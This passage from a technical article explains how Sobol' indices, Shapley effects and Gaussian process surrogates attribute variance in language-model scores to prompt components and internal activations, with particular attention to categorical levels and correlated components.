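Gaussian processes can share information between levels. The simplest categorical kernel has one correlation for prompts with the same level and a lower one for prompts with different levels, so it treats every pair of different levels as equally similar. Da Veiga (2025) points out in *Distributional encoding for Gaussian process regression with qualitative inputs* that one-hot columns lead to essentially the same kernel. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) describes a version in which each level has its own parameter, so an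 unusual level can be less similar to all the others.

If an analyst knows that the levels form groups, the kernel can use one correlation within groups and others between them. *Group kernels for Gaussian process metamodels with categorical inputs* (2018) presents this approach for a nuclear engineering simulation in which one input had more than 90 levels. For prompts, the groups could include professional personas and fictional characters.

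*Latent-variable* Gaussian processes learn the similarities between levels from the scores. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *A Latent Variable Approach to Gaussian Process Modeling*, place each level at a point on a plane and apply an ordinary smooth kernel to the distances between points. They use two dimensions because three equally similar levels can't all be the same distance apart on a line. For $m$ levels, this takes $2m-3$ parameters, compared with $m(m-1)/2$ for a separate correlation between every pair. With 20 levels, that is 37 parameters instead of 190.

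Zhang and colleagues justify the small map with a physical argument. If a simulation includes three lubricants, they must differ in measurable properties such as viscosity, and the combined effect of those properties usually has few dimensions. The argument is weaker for texts, which can affect a language model in many unrelated ways. *A General Framework For Modeling Gaussian Process with Qualitative and Quantitative Factors* (Deng and Wu, 2026) notes that the usual kernel allows only positive correlations between levels, whereas a linear kernel also allows negative ones. Two instructions that push the answer in opposite directions might need a negative correlation.

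Da Veiga describes each level by the scores observed with it, which avoids estimating a map. *Target encoding* replaces a level with its average score, and *distributional encoding* uses the whole distribution of its scores. On four engineering problems, such encodings usually predicted better than the latent-variable method. But neither can detect a pure exclusive-or. In the example about whether chickens or dogs lay eggs, both animals have scores of 0 and 1 equally often, so each encoding represents them identically. The surrogate would then give the choice of animal a total index of 0 instead of 1.

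Trees don't need distances between levels, since a split can send any set of levels to one side and the rest to the other. Eight levels allow 127 such splits. *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (2017) warns about levels that exist in the population but are missing from the training data. The software must send them somewhere, and the rule in a widely used random-forest program can systematically bias the predictions.

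### Text embeddings and unseen levels

Prompt levels are texts, so an embedding model can assign them positions without any scores. These positions fit Deng and Wu's framework as latent variables fixed in advance. A surrogate can then predict the effect of an untried persona, assuming that texts with similar embeddings affect the language model similarly.

In the arithmetic experiment, "Pretend you're a math expert" and "Ignore what I say next" lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by nearly the same amount, though the two instructions have little in common. This gives some reason to doubt that a surrogate can predict an instruction's effect from its embedding. With only seven texts, there is also hardly any data for learning which differences in embedding matter.

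A text component gets one index even when it is represented by an embedding, because the embedding's coordinates all change together when the text changes. Giving each coordinate its own index would repeat the mistake of treating dummy columns as separate inputs.

| Surrogate | Assumption about levels | Prediction for an unseen level |
|---|---|---|
| Free value per level | None | None |
| Same-or-different kernel | All pairs equally similar | Close to the average of known levels |
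| Group kernel | Similarity depends only on the groups | Follows its group, once someone assigns it |
| Latent-variable map | A few dimensions capture the differences | None without a further model to place it |
| Distributional encoding | Levels with similar scores behave alike | Possible with other data on that level |
| Trees | Levels fall into groups | Depends on the software |
| Text embeddings | Similar texts have similar effects | Follows the most similar texts |

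Da Veiga's "other data" can come from a simulation of the same system that needs less computation. For prompts, an analyst could try scores from a smaller language model, although the arithmetic experiment shows how differently two models can respond to the same instructions.

To test the surrogate's predictions for unseen levels, the analyst has to hold out every prompt that contains a certain level, fit the surrogate to the rest, and repeat this for other levels. The usual test on randomly held-out prompts doesn't check these predictions, because those prompts mostly contain levels that also appear in the fitting data. If the errors are large, the indices can still be accurate for the levels on the list, but the surrogate gives no basis for extending them to other texts.

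## Components that do not vary independently

When components are independent, the variance shares add up to 1 and a total index equals the first-order index plus interactions. In prompts from real use, components often depend on each other, and then both of these rules from the earlier sections can fail.

### Where dependence comes from

Some of the dependence between components comes from the software that assembles the prompts. A service may add "Cite your source" mainly when its search has found a document, so the instruction and a document appear together in its logs far more often than they would by chance.

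Two components may also fail to vary independently because they contradict each other, so that no sensible prompt would include both. Suppose the score is 0.5 with no formatting instruction, 0.5 with "Answer in one word", 0.7 with "Explain step by step" and 0.1 with both. In a full grid with equal weights, the interaction accounts for 47% of the variance. The step-by-step instruction lowers the average score from 0.5 to 0.4, although it raises the score by 0.2 when the one-word instruction is absent. Treating the two instructions as levels of one component solves this problem, because they then never occur together.

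A model accepts a limited number of tokens, so a longer conversation leaves less room for documents. Suppose a prompt always contains exactly two of three documents, each pair is equally likely, and the score is 1 if document 1 is present and 0 otherwise. The first-order indices for documents 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. All three total indices are 0, because knowing whether any two of the documents are present determines whether the third is. Dropping every component with a total index of 0 would therefore remove document 1, the only document that affects the score.

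The order of passages creates the same difficulty, since two passages can't both come first. In both cases the analyst can restore independence by making the selection or ordering rule part of the function. Each document gets an independent random priority, and the software includes the two documents with the highest priorities or sorts the passages by priority. The usual formulas then hold with the priorities as inputs. In the example with three documents, the total indices of the priorities are 0.75, 0.375 and 0.375. Documents 2 and 3 now have an effect because their priorities help determine whether document 1 is included.

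Retrieved documents also tend to overlap in content. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for the documents behind a model's answer. It omits one step of a standard approximation because that step assumes independence, which overlapping documents violate. But shared content alone doesn't make the *presence* of two documents dependent. If the analyst includes each document by a separate coin toss, the overlap appears as an interaction, as with the two passages that each suffice. Dependence arises when the search tends to return both documents or neither, which is likely if their texts are similar.

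### A large index for an unused component

Suppose a model answers correctly when the prompt contains a certain document and incorrectly otherwise. Let $d$ be +1 if the document is present and −1 if it is absent, and let the score be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the score equals $d$. Some prompts also contain a reminder to cite a source, which has no effect on the answer. Its presence or absence is coded the same way, as $r$. The document and the reminder each appear in half of the logged prompts, but in 90% of the prompts they are both present or both absent, so the correlation between $d$ and $r$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

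| Component | $S_i$ | $ST_i$ | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document ($d$) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Reminder ($r$) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Sum | 1.64 | 0.36 | 1 |

When the reminder is present, nine prompts in ten have the document, so the average score is 0.8. Without the reminder, the average is −0.8. These averages have a variance of 0.64, and the total variance is 1, so $S_r = 0.64$. But once the document is fixed, the reminder changes nothing, so $ST_r = 0$. Fixing the reminder leaves a variance of $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$, which is the document's total index.

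The total index is no longer the first-order index plus interactions, because that would require an interaction of −0.64 for each component, and the score has no interactions. The variance that the reminder explains (0.64) and the variance that remains (0.36) still add up to 1, as the identity behind the total index requires. But the reminder now explains variance that is due to the document, so the remaining variance is less than the document's whole effect.

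Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive the same pattern for two normally distributed inputs with any correlation $\rho$. The used input has a first-order index of 1 and a total index of $1 - \rho^2$, while the unused input has a first-order index of $\rho^2$ and a total index of 0. They conclude that if a component has a positive first-order index and a total index of zero, the other components are enough to calculate the score, and the component is correlated with them.

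The Shapley effects, which average the explained variance that each component adds over all orders, still add up to 1. If the document comes first, it adds 1 and the reminder adds 0. If the reminder comes first, it adds 0.64 and the document adds 0.36. The Shapley effects are therefore 0.68 for the document and 0.32 for the reminder. The document's Shapley effect lies between its two Sobol' indices, but the total index is the lower one. A Shapley effect can also fall outside the two indices. In an example from Iooss and Prieur, the output is $X_1 + X_2X_3$, and $X_1$ and $X_3$ are correlated. With equal variances and a correlation of about 0.71, both Sobol' indices of $X_3$ are 0.25 and its Shapley effect is 0.29.

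The reminder gets almost a third of the credit for something it doesn't do. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) calls this "Shapley's joke" and proposes an alternative. Proportional marginal effects also add up to 1, but they weight some orders more than others, so that a component the function doesn't need gets exactly zero. With two components, the effects are the total indices rescaled to add up to 1, so the document gets 1 and the reminder gets 0.

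The two methods can also disagree about components that both matter. If the score is $3d + r$ and the correlation is close to 1, the Shapley effects are about 0.5 each, while the proportional marginal effects are 0.9 and 0.1. The proportional marginal effects reflect the coefficients better, but they depend entirely on the rare prompts in which one text appears without the other, so an analyst with few such prompts would estimate them badly. They also require that no component be fully determined by the others, which rules out the example with exactly two of three documents. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends using both measures. For the reminder, they would show that its presence predicts the score but doesn't affect it.

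### Independent or observed frequencies

Much of the problem disappears if the analyst ignores the logs and tosses a separate coin to decide whether to include each text. The document then has an index of 1 and the reminder has an index of 0 by every measure. But half of the prompts contain one text without the other, compared with a tenth of the logged prompts. In other designs, the additional prompts may be ones that nobody would write, like the prompt with contradictory instructions.

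Researchers have debated this choice mainly for Shapley values of single predictions. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for *interventional* distributions, which set some inputs and let the rest vary as they would anyway, over conditional distributions from observed data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts this with the position of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who argued for conditional distributions in risk management. They objected that the interventional approach evaluates the model at implausible inputs and can give correlated inputs very large attributions.

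Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the application, and they test this with two experiments. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers replaced each applicant's feature values with the averages, starting with the features that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ordered features by interventional values, because the observational values gave credit to features that the model barely used. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. The observational values identified more of the 40, because the fitted model used some genes from correlated groups and left out others that were just as relevant.

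Most questions about prompts resemble the first experiment. A developer considering deleting the reminder will create prompts that have the document but not the reminder, so the index should give those prompts enough weight. The observed frequencies are better for explaining why last month's answers varied. In that analysis, $S_r = 0.64$ means that the reminder's presence predicts a right answer well, but not that adding the reminder to more prompts would help. The prediction is useful if the logs don't record the documents.

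Credit for unused inputs can also be informative. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without giving it people's body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. They suggest using such credit to detect models that rely indirectly on a sensitive attribute. Similarly, a language model might respond to a user's age through their writing style, even though the prompt never mentions age.

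With a noiseless full grid, the analyst doesn't have to choose, because reweighting the same scores gives both sets of indices.

The sampling design can produce impossible indices when components are correlated. If tables $A$ and $B$ both contain logged prompts, a hybrid row takes the document's level from an unrelated prompt. This breaks the correlation, but the variance in the denominator still comes from the logs. Suppose the score is $d - r$, where the two texts' levels $d$ and $r$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The variance in the logs is then only $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, because the two levels mostly cancel. Half the mean squared difference between the scores for $A$ and the hybrid is 1, so the Jansen estimator gives the document a total index of $1 / 0.4 = 2.5$, although a share of variance cannot exceed 1.

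For the score $d + r$, the same mistake gives 0.28, a plausible value, but the correct total index is 0.10 for the observed frequencies and 0.50 for independent components. The analyst has to take the replacement level from a prompt with the same levels of all the other components to estimate the first, and draw every column of $A$ and $B$ independently to estimate the second.

### Grouping and the generalised ANOVA

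If the dependence is confined to a few components, the simplest solution is to treat them as one. Francom and Nachtsheim note that Sobol' indices require either independent inputs or independent subsets of inputs. If the instruction and the document in the first section's three-component example had a correlation of 0.8, and the persona stayed independent of both, the instruction and document could be grouped. The group's first-order and total indices would both be 0.97, and the persona's would both be 0.03. These shares add up to 1 and have their usual interpretation. Iooss and Prieur find grouping unsatisfactory because the analyst may still need to know how much each member of the group matters.

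The *generalised functional ANOVA* addresses this by keeping separate terms for dependent components. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, require each term to be uncorrelated only with functions of some of its own components. The interaction between the instruction and the document must therefore be uncorrelated with any function of either one, but the separate terms of the two may be correlated with each other. In the example the decomposition is

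$$f = 0.58 + 0.10a + 0.20b + 0.05c + 0.10(ab - 0.8).$$

The average of $ab$ is now 0.8, so subtracting 0.8 gives the interaction term a mean of zero. The index of a term includes its covariances with other terms:

$$S_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u) + \sum_v \mathrm{Cov}(f_u, f_v)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The sum covers every term $v$ except those whose components include all of $u$'s or all belong to $u$. The instruction's term has a variance of 0.010 and a covariance with the document's term of $0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.8 = 0.016$. The variance of the score is 0.0881, so the instruction's index is $(0.010 + 0.016)/0.0881 \approx 0.30$.

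| | $S_i$ | $ST_i$ | Shapley effect | Generalised index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction ($a$) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Document ($b$) | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Persona ($c$) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Instruction × document | | | | 0.04 |

The last two columns add up to 1, apart from rounding. The interaction's share falls from 0.16 when the components were independent to 0.04 because observing an interaction requires cases where one text appears without the other, and these are rare in the logs.

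Unlike Shapley effects, the generalised indices also give the reminder an index of 0 when the score equals $d$, because the reminder then has no term of its own. Their disadvantage is that an index can be negative. If the score is $3d - r$, the document's index is 1.27 and the reminder's is −0.27. The reminder lowers the score but usually comes with the document, so it reduces the variation that the document causes. The negative index describes the logs correctly but is hard to present as a share of the variation, so it is clearer to report the variance and the covariance separately.

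Chastaing and colleagues also assume that no combination is rarer than some fixed fraction of its probability under independence. In the logs, the document appears without the reminder in 5% of prompts, compared with 25% under independence, so the fraction is one fifth. If the two texts always appeared together, the fraction would be zero and their proof would not apply. The exact method of Ferrere and colleagues still works in such cases, though its result may not be unique. For larger problems, *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) develops a numerical method for estimating the terms.

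### Replacing and deleting activations inside a model

Guo and colleagues (June 2026) faced the same problem when attributing variance to parts of a language model instead of parts of its prompt. Each of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Each of these 24 modules adds its activations to a running total. The activations all depend on the same prompt, so they can't vary independently.

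The researchers measured each module in two ways, using the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one as the score. A *swap* replaces the module's activations at the last token with those from another prompt, the donor, and *zeroing* replaces them with zeros. For both, the index is the mean squared change in the score divided by twice the variance of the original scores, as in the Jansen estimator. To keep the combination of activations realistic, they chose each donor from the ten most similar prompts, with similarity judged by the score and by how much each layer contributed to it.

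On 500 pairs of prompts about facts, the first MLP had the largest swap index, 0.181. Its zeroing index was about 0.078, so swapping had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing. Three standard importance measures ranked the same module only 9th, 11th and 13th of 24. In one example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". After a swap with activations from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" dropped to 95th among the predictions.

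Further swaps controlled what the donor prompt had in common with the original. When the subject and relation (such as "is a citizen of") both differed, the first MLP's swap index was 0.214. It fell to 0.081 if the relation was the same, but only to 0.172 if the subject was the same. In the attention module of layer 9 (counting from 0), sharing the subject lowered the index more, from 0.067 to 0.014. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important module was also in the first layer, but it was the attention module, and zeroing it had more effect than swapping it. The first MLP had the highest ratio of swapping effect to zeroing effect, 5.37.

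A swap index can be larger than a zeroing index even if no content is especially harmful, so a larger swap index doesn't by itself show that wrong content does more damage than missing content, as Guo and colleagues suggest it does. Suppose a module's contribution to the score has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Swapping in content from an unrelated donor changes the score by the difference between two random contributions, which has a mean square of $2\sigma^2$. Zeroing removes a single contribution, which has a mean square of $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$. Swapping therefore has twice the effect of zeroing when the average contribution is zero, and the ratio can't exceed 2 in this simple model. The ratio of 2.31 could be due to sampling error, but the ratio of 5.37 suggests that the language model's response is far from linear.

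The study also gives a bound on the error from dependence. Let $\overline{ST}$ be the swap index with unlimited data and $ST^*$ the total index that independent activations would have. Then

$$\left|\overline{ST} - ST^*\right| \le \frac{16B\,\varepsilon_{\text{int}} + 3\,\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}}{v_0}.$$

$B$ is the largest absolute value of the score, and $v_0$ is a lower bound on its variance under independence. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ measures how far the swap is from an exact replacement, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$ measures how much dependence changes the variance and the mean squared differences. Matching donors reduces $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ but not $\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$.

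The bound is loose. For the score $d - r$ with exact replacement and a correlation of only 0.1, it allows an error of 0.30, while the true error is 0.06. At a correlation of 0.8, the bound's conditions don't hold. In a real model nobody knows the two errors, so we can use the bound to understand what can go wrong, but not to calculate an interval for the index.

A total index can't exceed 1 if the components are independent, so Guo and colleagues treat an estimate above 1 as a warning sign and exclude the module. In GPT-2 small, the estimate exceeded 1 for 3 of the 72 combinations of module and task, all in the first layer and none in factual recall. In one of them, swapping the first MLP moved the right word from first place to 3,408th and filled the top predictions with words from the donor prompt. In their simulation, using random donors instead of closely matched ones raised one estimate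 from about 0.01 to above 1.

An estimate below 1 can still be invalid, as the calculation for $d + r$ shows. According to the study, an estimate above 1 can also result from too few pairs or a very small variance, rather than from dependence. The limit of 1 applies to replacements drawn from the component's own distribution. Zeros are not drawn from it, so zeroing can give an estimate above 1 even when the components are independent. For example, if deleting a document lowers every score by 0.5 and the scores have a variance of 0.01, the zeroing formula gives $0.25/0.02 = 12.5$.

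Much of the procedure could carry over to prompts. To measure a retrieved document's effect under realistic conditions, the analyst can replace it with the document from a similar logged prompt and compare the result with deleting it. Varying how closely this donor prompt matches the original would show how much the matching matters. For the first MLP, estimates stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 as donors ranged from the nearest prompt to random pairs. Matching would matter much more for the document and the reminder, where donors that agree on the reminder give the document a total index of 0.36 and random donors give it 1.
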